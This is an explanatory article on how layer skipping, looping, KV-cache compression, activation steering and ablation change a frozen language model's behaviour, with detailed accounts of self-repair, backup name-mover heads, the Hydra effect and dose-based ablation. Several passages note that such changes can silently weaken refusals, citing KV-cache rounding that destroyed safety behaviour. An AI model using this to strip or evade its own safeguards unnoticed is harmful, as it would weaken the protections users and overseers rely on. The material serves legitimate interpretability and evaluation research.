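# Does Changing How a Frozen Language Model Computes Quietly Change Its Behavior?

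## What it means to alter a model without changing its weights

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and on the sequence of calculations that combines those weights with the input. Fine-tuning, the best-known way to adapt a trained model, changes the weights. Other methods leave the weights alone and change the calculations. An engineer can skip some of the model's layers to save time, run others twice to try to improve its answers, discard or round off part of what the model stores about earlier text, or add a vector to its internal state to push its answers in a chosen direction.

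A *frozen model* is one whose original weights stay fixed, even if the computation around them changes. An *architectural intervention* is a change to which computations a frozen model runs, in what order, or on what internal values. Such changes usually require few resources and are easy to undo. The developers' test results may not hold after an intervention, even though the weights are the same, because the developers ran the usual computation when they measured how often the model refused harmful requests or how well its confidence matched its accuracy. Finding out how much of that behavior survives requires comparing the altered model with the unmodified copy, called the *reference model*.

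### One token's path through a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, its embedding, with a few hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, or layers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, has 32 of them. Every block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. If x is the vector that enters a block, the vector that leaves it is

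x_next = x + attention(x) + feed-forward(x + attention(x))

The attention part computes an update from x, and the block adds that update to x instead of overwriting it. The feed-forward part computes a second update from the sum, and the block adds that too.

The equation leaves out normalization. Before each part runs, the model rescales a copy of the running vector to a standard size and passes that copy to the part, leaving the running vector's own length unchanged. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that modern models consistently normalize at this point, and that some, such as Llama 2, rescale by the root mean square of the vector's entries. Because of this rescaling, adding a large vector to the running vector shrinks the share of everything else in what later parts receive.

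After the last block, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the *residual stream*. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier components, and it does no processing of its own. If one treats the last normalization as a fixed scaling, the final scores are a linear function of this sum, so one can split each score into a contribution from every component, as Ferrando and colleagues do. Removing a component does more than subtract its term from the sum, because it also changes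 the input from which every later component computes its output.

Some recent models use hyper-connections, which expand the single stream into several parallel streams with learned mixing between them (*mHC-SSM*, 2026). Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs, lists a four-stream version in Tencent's Hy4 of November 2026. The equation above covers the ordinary single-stream case.

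### Queries, keys, values and the cache

The attention part has several heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head computes three short vectors from the normalized stream, called the query, key and value. It scores every token up to and including the current one by taking the dot product of that token's key with the current token's query. A softmax turns the scores into weights. The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors and maps the result back to the width of the stream. An earlier token's key therefore governs how much weight it gets, and its value governs what it contributes.

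Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later text never changes an earlier token's keys and values. The model can therefore compute them once and store them in the *KV cache*. During *prefill*, the model processes the prompt and fills the cache. During *decoding*, it generates the answer one token at a time. At each step, every block uses the newest token's query to attend to the whole cache and adds that token's key and value to it.

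The cache takes a lot of memory. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives its size as 2 × L × H × D × S × b bytes, for L blocks, H key-value heads, D numbers per head, S tokens and b bytes per number. The 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. A model in the style of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights has 80 blocks, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At 2 bytes per number, its cache takes 320 KiB per token, or about 40 GiB for a single prompt of 128K tokens, which is the entire memory of the smaller version of Nvidia's A100 processor. One hundred simultaneous requests of 32K tokens each need nearly 1 TiB.

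### Where a frozen model can change

The forward pass offers four places to intervene.

| Place | What an engineer or researcher does there | Usual motive |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a head or a layer | Replaces it with zero, an average or a value from another input (*ablation*), or removes the component for good | Study; speed and memory when the removal is permanent |
| Route through the blocks | Skips blocks, repeats them or changes their order | Speed when skipping, capability when repeating |
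| KV cache | Drops the entries of some earlier tokens, or stores entries with fewer bits | Memory, and speed on long texts |
| Residual stream | Adds a vector at one or more blocks while the model runs | Steering, for example toward truthfulness or away from toxic text; study |

An intervention in one of the places in the table can also affect another. Li and Harris (2026) point out in *SafeDepth* that skipping a block for one token leaves a gap in the cache, because the token never produces a key and a value at that block for later tokens to use. An intervention can act during prefill, decoding or both. One that acts only on the prompt still affects the whole answer, because decoding keeps using the keys and values from the altered prefill.

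Interventions also differ in whether they involve training. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats a few middle layers of already trained models and adds no parameters. Such methods may still need data to choose which layers to repeat or to compute a steering vector, but they don't optimize any weights. Other methods train small parts added to a frozen model. In SafeDepth, a router decides for each token whether to run or skip each block, and a small adapter network replaces the output of any skipped block. If such a model refuses more or less often than the original, the cause could be the skipping itself or what the router and adapters learned.

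Fine-tuning, by contrast, updates the model's own weights. Low-rank adaptation, a common variant that uses fewer resources, is a borderline case because it trains small matrices whose product is added to the original weight matrices. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classes it as a parametric update, which seems right, because the addition amounts to a new set of weights. The paper lists the "activation path" separately, as one of the other things a modification can change.

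The distinction has some legal significance. Afdideh and colleagues describe a threshold of one third of the original training compute in the European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose AI, which helps determine whether someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations. They cite Hacker and Holweg's argument that this measure may miss techniques such as activation steering, which can change behavior substantially with negligible compute.

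### Why the same weights can behave differently

The weights determine what a block does with a given input, but an engineer can still change which inputs the block gets. Training adjusted all the blocks together, so block 21, say, became useful on the states that blocks 1 to 20 normally produce. If an engineer skips block 20, block 21 receives a state that lacks one expected update, and training never corrected its response to such a state. Chen and colleagues make the same argument about repetition, noting that the layers after a repeated section "are not trained to receive" the state that extra full passes produce. They found that plain repetition lowered performance almost universally.

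Looping layers is not a problem in itself. Raschka lists several late-2026 models that loop layers by design, including GLM-5.4, which runs layers 27 to 54 twice for every token. Those models were trained with the second pass, but a model trained to run each layer once was not optimized for it.

The point applies equally to the late stages of training, when developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests or follow instructions. Those stages only rewarded refusals that the full computation produced, so the model was never trained to refuse with blocks missing or the cache half empty.

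When an intervention changes the output of one block, the effect at the top of the model depends on the later blocks. *SIEVE* (2026), a study of making vision-language models forget selected content, gives a bound on this effect when the weights are fixed. If each later block can magnify a difference in its input by at most some factor K, the change at the top is at most the size of the original change multiplied by the K of every later block. The bound allows a small change to grow through many layers, but the change can also shrink. The bound applies only to internal states. Whether the model picks a different token also depends on how close the choice was, so a small shift can change the token when two are nearly tied, and a large shift can leave it the same when one is well ahead.

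A model can probably tolerate some changes to how it computes, because when a block is skipped, the residual stream still carries its input forward intact. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that layers in the second half of the network mostly refine a prediction that is already taking shape and have little influence on later computations. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which researchers deleted, swapped or repeated middle layers without catastrophic loss. But that finding applies only to what the researchers measured, and a stable score on a knowledge test is weak evidence that a model's refusals are unchanged.

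### Three levels of preservation

A claim that an intervention preserves a model can mean at least three things.

The strictest standard for unchanged behavior is that the *output distribution* stays the same, meaning that the original and altered models assign the same probability to every possible next token given the same preceding text. One measure of the difference between two distributions is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no possible token.

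A weaker claim is that the model's decisions stay the same. A *token flip* is a position where the modified model's most likely next token differs from the reference model's. An *answer flip* is a test question whose answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

In most cases, a still weaker claim is that the *rates of relevant behavior* stay the same. The modified model would refuse the same share of harmful requests as the original, follow instructions as often, and be as well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

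In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared BERT, an older language model, with compressed copies of it on text classification, and they measured changes in decisions and distributions separately. "Label loyalty" is the share of inputs on which the original and compressed models choose the same label, and "probability loyalty" compares their full probability distributions. They wanted both measures because a compressed model can choose the same labels while its probabilities drift, which could ruin its calibration.

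If two models' output distributions match exactly, the other kinds of agreement follow, apart from differences caused by random sampling. An approximate match guarantees much less. Suppose the reference model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and "no" 0.49, and the modified model reverses them. Total variation is only 0.02, but the decision changes. If "yes" instead falls from 0.95 to 0.75 and "no" rises to 0.25, total variation is ten times as large, but the decision stays the same. A single early change can also make the rest of two answers diverge, since each model continues from its own text. In *SemanticFold* (2026), which tests a way of shortening a model's internal sequence, the original and compressed runs of one model agreed on the first token for 31 of 50 prompts and on the whole output for 9.

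Two models can each refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests but answer a different five, so equal refusal rates don't show that the models make the same individual decisions. A *refusal flip* is a request that the reference model refuses and the modified model answers. A flip leaves the overall rate unchanged if the modified model also refuses a request that the reference model answers.

Which level matters depends on the use. A chatbot operator can usually accept different wording at the same quality. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) notes that some systems need exact agreement, such as those that reuse stored outputs or run regression tests between model versions.

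### The usual checks and what they can miss

The most common check is *perplexity*. The tester runs the model over an existing text, averages the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token, and takes the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Because the model didn't write the text, perplexity doesn't measure the quality of its own answers. Testers also usually process the whole text at once, as in prefill, so an intervention that acts only during decoding doesn't affect the score.

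*Benchmark accuracy* is the share of a fixed set of questions that the model answers correctly. Refusal tests present harmful requests and count how many the model answers. Good tests also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, to catch *false refusals*, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Li and Harris use the same judge model, WildGuard, to assess the full responses to both kinds of request. When a test relies on a judge model, the judge's errors carry over into the results.

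A *silent change* is a change in behavior that a team's checks do not reveal. If rounding the cache weakened refusals but left perplexity unchanged, the change would be silent for a team that measured only perplexity, but not for a team that also ran a refusal test. Averages can hide changes because gains and losses cancel. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model's accuracy exactly equaled the original's, and in 128 of them some answers had changed.

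Similarity scores, which compare the internal states or outputs of the original and altered models, do not establish that the two behave the same way. According to Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, engineers commonly accept a compressed model if its perplexity is within about 1.15 times the original's, its accuracy falls within a confidence interval and its internal representations look similar. They report that some models passed such checks but, when told to list the steps of a written procedure, added steps that did not belong to it. A version of Mistral-7B with 1.07 times the original's perplexity added 1.7 more such steps per query than the original did. Because their method compresses the weights, the result is evidence that these checks can miss changes in behavior, but it does not show how often frozen models fail in the same way.

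All of these checks look for kinds of damage that someone anticipated. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for differences without being told in advance what they might be. The software compares the free-form answers of a base model and an altered copy to the same prompts, proposes plain-language descriptions of how the two differ, and tests those descriptions statistically.

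## Switching off attention heads and layers: artifacts and compensation

The most direct way to find out what an attention head or layer does is to ablate it and see how the model's answers change, but the results can mislead in two ways. The value that replaces the missing output can itself disrupt the model, which makes the component look more important than it is. Later components can also compensate for the loss, which makes the component look less important than it is. Researchers have studied these problems mainly to understand models, but the same problems affect anyone who permanently removes a component and wants to know how the model's behavior changed.

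### What replaces a deleted output

Later components still read the residual stream after an ablation, and if a head adds nothing to it, that amounts to adding a vector of zeros. Every ablation therefore involves a choice of replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the common choices with one of their own:

- *Zero ablation* replaces the output with zeros.
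- *Mean ablation* replaces it with the component's average output over a set of prompts.
- *Resample ablation* replaces it with the output that the component produces on another prompt, drawn at random.
- *Optimal ablation*, their own method, replaces it with the one fixed vector that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones.

M(x) is the model's original prediction on prompt x, and M(x, a) is its prediction with the component's output set to a. The optimal replacement a* is the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the prompts, where L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two predictions match and grows as they differ more. Li and Janson search for a* by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean output, without changing the model's weights.

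An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a head outputs a single number h, which the later parts of the model use to compute the right answer's lead over the wrong one. The model is right whenever the lead is above zero. Head A outputs 9.8 on half the prompts and 10.2 on the rest, and the lead is h − 8. Head B outputs −5 on half the prompts and 5 on the rest, and the lead is |h| − 3.

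| Replacement | Lead with head A ablated | Lead with head B ablated |
|---|---|---|
| None (normal run) | 1.8 or 2.2 | 2 |
| Zero | −8 | −3 |
| Mean | 2 | −3 |
| Resample | 1.8 or 2.2 | 2 |
| Optimal | about 2 | 2 |

Head A looks vital under zero ablation, where the model gets every prompt wrong, but unimportant under mean ablation, where it gets every prompt right. The head supplies a nearly constant 10 that later parts of the model rely on, and it carries almost no information about the particular prompt. Mean ablation is misleading for head B because the average of −5 and 5 is 0, a value the head never produces. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the rest of the model responds linearly to the component and error is measured by squared distance, but most of a transformer is far from linear.

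### Damage from the replacement itself

Li and Janson divide the harm from an ablation into two parts. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt. *Spoofing* is the harm from false information in the value that replaces the component's output. This false information either makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or conflicts with information from other components, so that later components receive a combination that never occurred in training.

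They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has only two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. If the component's output is replaced with its output on the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. The infinite loss greatly exaggerates the effect of removing the component's information.

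All four replacements carry equally little information about the current prompt, so the harm from deletion is the same for each. Optimal ablation always causes the least total harm of the four, because the harm from a random replacement is an average over fixed replacements, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Any harm another method causes beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing.

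The replacement caused most of the harm that the older methods measured. Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 feed-forward parts of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, on a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the sentence stops just before the name, which should be "Mary". For the median component, the harm under optimal ablation was 11% of the harm under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation.

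The choice of replacement also changes which components seem to matter most. Li and Janson compared other methods' rankings of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names and so disturbs little else. The counterfactual ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from optimal ablation, but only 0.59 with the ranking from zero ablation.

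Wang and colleagues had already avoided zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on a head's average output, as with head A. They replaced outputs with averages over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This preserves the information that a name belongs in a certain position but removes the information about which name it is. Resample ablation has a weakness when prompts differ in structure, because the replacement output at each position then comes from an unrelated word. Li and Janson found that resample ablation did much more harm on the names task, which uses many sentence templates, than on a task about years, which uses only one.

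Optimal ablation can err in the other direction. Li and Janson acknowledge that searching for the best constant may bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely when the task is complex, since spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. However, Wang and colleagues' results on the names task suggest that GPT-2 Small has something very like spare mechanisms.

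### Direct and total effects

Because removing a component also changes what later components receive, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate two kinds of effect, with definitions from causal inference:

- The *direct effect* of an ablation is the change in a token's score when every other component keeps its output from the normal run.
- The *total effect* is the change when all later components recompute their outputs from the altered stream.

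With the last normalization held fixed, the direct effect is the change in the component's direct contribution, its own term in the final score. This is easy to compute, but the total effect requires a new run of the model. One would expect the total effect to be larger in most cases, because an ablation removes the component's own term and should also disrupt whatever depends on the component.

If ablating a head lowers the correct token's score by less than the head's direct contribution, something has made up part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the score minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the score fell by 0.7 instead, self-repair would be −0.2, so the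 ablation would also have broken something downstream.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues came across compensation while trying to explain how GPT-2 Small picks the right name. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's score was 3.56 higher on average.

To find the heads that act on the output most directly, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a sentence about three other people, while holding all the other heads at their normal values. The feed-forward parts could still respond, so this measure is slightly broader than the direct effect defined above. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 (heads 6 and 9 in layer 9) and 10.0 (head 0 in layer 10) stood out for raising the lead. The researchers called these heads *name movers* because they attend to the right name and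 copy it to the output. Two *negative name movers*, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower those names' scores.

When Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, the lead fell by only 5%. They repeated the search on the ablated model and found that other heads had taken over much of the name movers' role. They called the eight with the largest effect *backup name movers*. Four of these attended to names and copied them much as the name movers do, and the other four behaved in more varied ways. Both negative name movers also pushed against the right name less than before, and 10.7 began to favor it slightly.

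In the unmodified model, the name movers contribute more to the right answer than any other heads do, but a researcher who only measured the effect of removing them would have concluded that they hardly matter. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

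McGrath and colleagues tested for the same behavior in a larger model and ablated larger parts of it. They used a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they ablated one whole attention or feed-forward layer at a time at the last token, using replacement values from 15 other prompts. They measured the score of the intact model's most likely next token, and how much each later layer contributed to that score before and after the ablation.

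Unexpectedly, the direct effect was larger than the total effect for most layers and prompts. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute much more to the answer than it had in the intact model. This is called the *Hydra effect*, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

McGrath and colleagues also found a different kind of compensation in the late feed-forward layers. In the intact model, many of these layers lower the score of the leading token, an effect they call *erasure*. When an ablation weakened the attention layer that had promoted the token, the feed-forward layers lowered its score less. The score can therefore recover without another component promoting the token in the attention layer's place.

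At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost score. The size of the compensation tracked the ablated layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from weaker erasure, while in earlier layers other attention layers contributed more. Compensation was incomplete at every layer past the thirteenth, and it did not prevent large total effects from ablating early layers, which contribute almost nothing directly.

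DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation. It might still contribute in models that use it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components and so favor networks that can cope without them, but they describe this as conjecture.

They also give a toy model of why an ablation alone can't distinguish the two mechanisms. The output is y = x + f, where x is the component's contribution, u is its normal value and f is the response of everything later. In pure erasure, f = −x, so the component's contribution never reaches the output, and y is 0 both before and after an ablation sets x to 0. In pure backup, f is 0 when x = u and u otherwise, so the component is the sole source of the output until the ablation, and y is u both before and after. The total effect is zero in both cases.

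### Normalization and erasure neurons

The experiments in GPT-2 Small and Chinchilla used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text. For most models, they used a million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of training text. They resample-ablated single heads in models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct contribution was largest.

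Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and very uneven. After ablating the same head, self-repair could make up almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, raising the correct token's score. For some heads with a sizable direct contribution, that contribution had no clear relation to the effect of ablation.

Part of the repair comes from the last normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that favors the correct token usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it tends to make the stream shorter. The division then uses a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer with no other component after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

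change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no head or neuron has changed its output in response.

Zero ablation exaggerates this effect. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on about 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation could raise the correct token's score even though the head had been increasing that score. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization fixed during the experiment.

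They estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers. They computed this only on the selected tokens, and limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. They treat this estimate as evidence that the mechanism matters, not as a precise share.

Rushing and Nanda also traced the erasure in feed-forward layers to individual neurons. If a head adds x to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. When the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x. A few neurons can account for much of this effect. When they ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the single most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last feed-forward layer restored at least 10% of the head's contribution on more than 40%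 of the selected tokens. But the neurons involved differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

They conclude that self-repair probably has no single explanation and that some of it may be a side effect of putting the model into states that never occur in normal use. They also discuss a broader hypothesis that the stream acts as a draft answer and many components correct its remaining errors, so a later head could do a job that an earlier one left undone. They support this by reporting that the backup name movers move names in some ordinary text, and begin to do so on the names task when given the stream that the name movers normally read. But they also note that some basic types of head don't seem to have any backup.

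### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that there is a single explanation after all, and that earlier studies couldn't have found it because each ablation tests only one replacement value. Testing one value can't distinguish a component that switches on after another is ablated from one that was always responding in proportion to its input. They therefore varied the replacement value in steps.

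They asked four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, to judge short factual statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured the lead of the right verdict over the wrong one, using only pairs that the model judged correctly. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the *core*, accounted for 53% to 57% of that lead.

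Let a be the activation of a core neuron on a statement, a′ its activation on the partner statement, and m the midpoint between them. If a researcher forces the neuron to the value v, the *dose* is

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, −1 gives it the value it has on the partner statement, and 0 sets it halfway between the two, where it no longer pushes the output toward either verdict.

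Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m is 4. On the true statement, setting the neuron to 4 gives a dose of 0, and setting it to 2 gives −1. Zero ablation gives 2 × 4 / (2 − 6) = −2, which pushes the neuron further toward "false" than the false statement does. On the false statement, zero ablation gives +2, which strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove.

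Mean ablation is better on average but not for every pair. If the neuron's average is 4, the pair above gets a dose of 0, but a pair with activations of 5.5 and 4.5 gets −2, because the formula divides by the small difference between them. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation doses reached 5.1 in magnitude. In a balanced set of statements, resample ablation is close to a coin flip between a dose of +1, which changes nothing, and −1, which reverses the signal. Some of the unevenness in earlier results could arise because researchers unknowingly gave different prompts different doses.

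To measure how a later component responds, Ahmad and colleagues first held the core at a chosen dose. They then gave one later neuron, or a similar unit that always writes in the same direction, the activation it would have on the partner statement in the same altered model. The resulting drop in the right verdict's lead is that direction's contribution, E. It is positive if the direction supports the verdict and negative if it opposes it. They found that E follows a straight line,

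E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core and γ is the strength of the coupling to it. If γ is positive, the direction passes the core's signal on, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a *relay*. If γ is negative, it works against the core's signal, and they call it a *counterweight*.

For example, a counterweight with own = 0.1 and γ = −0.3 contributes −0.2 in the normal model (λ = 1), so it opposes the right verdict. Removing the core's signal (λ = 0) changes its contribution to +0.1. In an ordinary ablation study, this direction would appear to have started compensating for the missing signal, but the rule that determines its contribution hasn't changed.

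Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose which directions to test, picking those that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. A nonzero slope shows that a direction responds to the core, but doesn't by itself establish that the response follows a straight line. The high share of counterweights may not hold for components in general, because Ahmad and colleagues selected these for their vocabulary.

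### Did the compensation exist before the ablation?

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, and then tested it by running the models at +½ and −½. The lines predicted the new measurements with a median error of 9% of each direction's range, and explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is evidence for a straight line, because a component that switches on would stay flat until the loss reached some level and then jump.

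The weights also suggest that the coupling is part of the trained network and not a product of the experiment. Directions whose input weights lined up more closely with the core's output tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The alignment can't predict whether a direction will be a relay or a counterweight. The base versions of the models, before instruction tuning, showed the same response.

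Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Rushing and Nanda measured a share of a head's contribution and replaced its output with unrelated values, which tend to shorten the residual stream vector. Ahmad and colleagues exchanged one neuron's normal value for another, which is much less likely to shorten it.

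The older results partly fit the new account. McGrath and colleagues' toy case of erasure, f = −x, is a straight line with slope −1, and they had already described compensation in Chinchilla as approximately linear. But their toy case of backup is a switch, a description the dose law is meant to replace.

The most direct comparison is on the names task. Ahmad and colleagues gave graded doses to two of the name movers in GPT-2 Small, 9.6 and 9.9, and measured the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. The negative name mover 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next. As the law predicts, 10.7 opposes the right name in the normal model and opposed it less after Wang and colleagues' ablation. The response of the other negative name mover, 11.10, was curved but became nearly straight once Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 as well.

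The backup heads give weaker evidence that the opposition exists beforehand. Of the eight that Wang and colleagues identified, two are in layer 9, so changes to other heads in that layer can't affect them. Two others, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes too small to distinguish from zero, although they were among the four that most resembled name movers. The remaining four followed the law, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The experiments aren't equivalent, because Wang and colleagues removed three name movers entirely, while Ahmad and colleagues altered two and left 10.0 alone. Even so, the strongest evidence comes from a head that was never a backup, and some of the original backup heads provide the weakest.

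"Opposition" here means that a component has a negative slope, so it counteracts changes in the core's signal. Such a component may still favor the right answer. Head 10.0, for example, is a name mover that raises the right name's score, and its slope is negative too. A component can also have a slope while contributing nothing in the normal model, if its "own" part happens to cancel the rest. On this account, a fixed rule of response exists before the ablation, but one can't always detect it by looking at the intact model.

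Ahmad and colleagues' evidence covers one true-or-false task, read at a single token, and ten heads of one small model. The law holds only for doses between −1 and +1, the range of activations that the paired prompts naturally produce, and the response levels off beyond that. Common ablations often fall outside this range. On the names task, mean ablation of head 9.6 fell outside it for 40% of the prompt pairs. The tests at ±½ lie between doses already used for the fit, so they show that the response is smooth but can't exclude every other smooth curve. Each point on a line is an average over hundreds of pairs, and such averages can look smooth even if a component switches on abruptly at a different dose for each pair.

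Ahmad and colleagues accept that their work doesn't rule out that a component with no coupling in the normal model could switch on after an ablation. The dose law accounts well for the cases they measured and is better tested than the switch explanation, but it hasn't replaced that explanation in every case. They conjecture that the same mechanism explains why refusals partly return after someone removes the internal direction associated with refusing, but they offer no evidence yet.

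### What an ablation can verify

A small measured effect from removing a component shows only that the rest of the model, still intact, could do without it on the prompts tested. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small could do the names task well after they removed any one feed-forward part except the first, but couldn't do it at all when they removed all the feed-forward parts after the first. An engineer who tests components one at a time and then removes all those that seemed safe to remove may therefore remove both a component and its backup.

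Testing a few combinations may not be enough either. To check whether their 26-head circuit fully accounted for the names task, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. The results stayed close when they removed heads at random or by type. When they searched for the combinations that made the results differ most, the gap reached 87% of the model's normal lead.

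Compensation benefits someone who only wants to use the altered model, and for that purpose the total effect is the right thing to measure. But self-repair varies so much from token to token that measurements on some prompts are a poor guide to others. These experiments also scored one token at a time, usually a name, a fact or a verdict, so they don't show whether a model that still predicts the right name after an ablation would also still refuse a harmful request.

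Compensation could itself change a model's behavior without changing its accuracy. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers hold down the model's confidence so that its loss is lower when it is wrong. If an ablation leaves the answer unchanged because such components now suppress it less, accuracy will stay the same, but the model may be more or less confident than it should be. None of these studies measured calibration, so this is only a possibility.

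A component can have a large measured effect without normally doing the job that failed. Suppose a model starts to answer harmful requests after someone zeroes a head. The head might detect harm, or it might supply a constant, like head A in the invented example, that later harm-detecting components need in order to work. Repeating the test with a mean or optimal replacement would help to tell the two apart. If refusals return when a fixed vector replaces the head's output, the head's information about the particular request wasn't needed.

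The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy than for deciding whether to use the altered model. An engineer who removes an attention layer to save computation performs a zero ablation that stays in place, so any damage from the zeros affects the model's users. But if the zeros cause most of the damage, replacing them with a stored constant may repair much of it with little extra computation. Li and Janson note that some methods for shrinking networks already leave a trained constant in place of a removed part.

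## Counting changed decisions in 802 altered models

A modified model can score the same as the original on a test and still answer many of the questions differently. Suppose both models answer 1,000 questions, and the modification turns 60 right answers wrong and corrects 60 wrong ones. Accuracy stays the same, so it doesn't show that 12% of the answers have flipped. Some of those flips might also appear between two runs of the original.

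Perplexity averages over every token of a text, so it can hide a large change at a single token. If the probability of one token in 1,000 falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the rest stay the same, perplexity rises by only about 0.2% (a factor of 9^(1/1000)). If that token is the first word of a refusal, the model may no longer refuse. Perplexity also depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the text continues with the third. A modification that swaps the first two probabilities changes the model's most likely token but leaves perplexity the same.

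*Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which rounding the KV cache destroyed a model's safety behavior while accuracy and perplexity barely changed.

### Answer flips at similar accuracy

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced answer flips as a measure for compressed language models, counting only changes from right to wrong or wrong to right. An earlier measure, label loyalty, counted changed labels in BERT, but Dutta and colleagues studied much larger models that generate text. Their multiple-choice counts would have been 20–40% higher if they had included changes from one wrong option to another.

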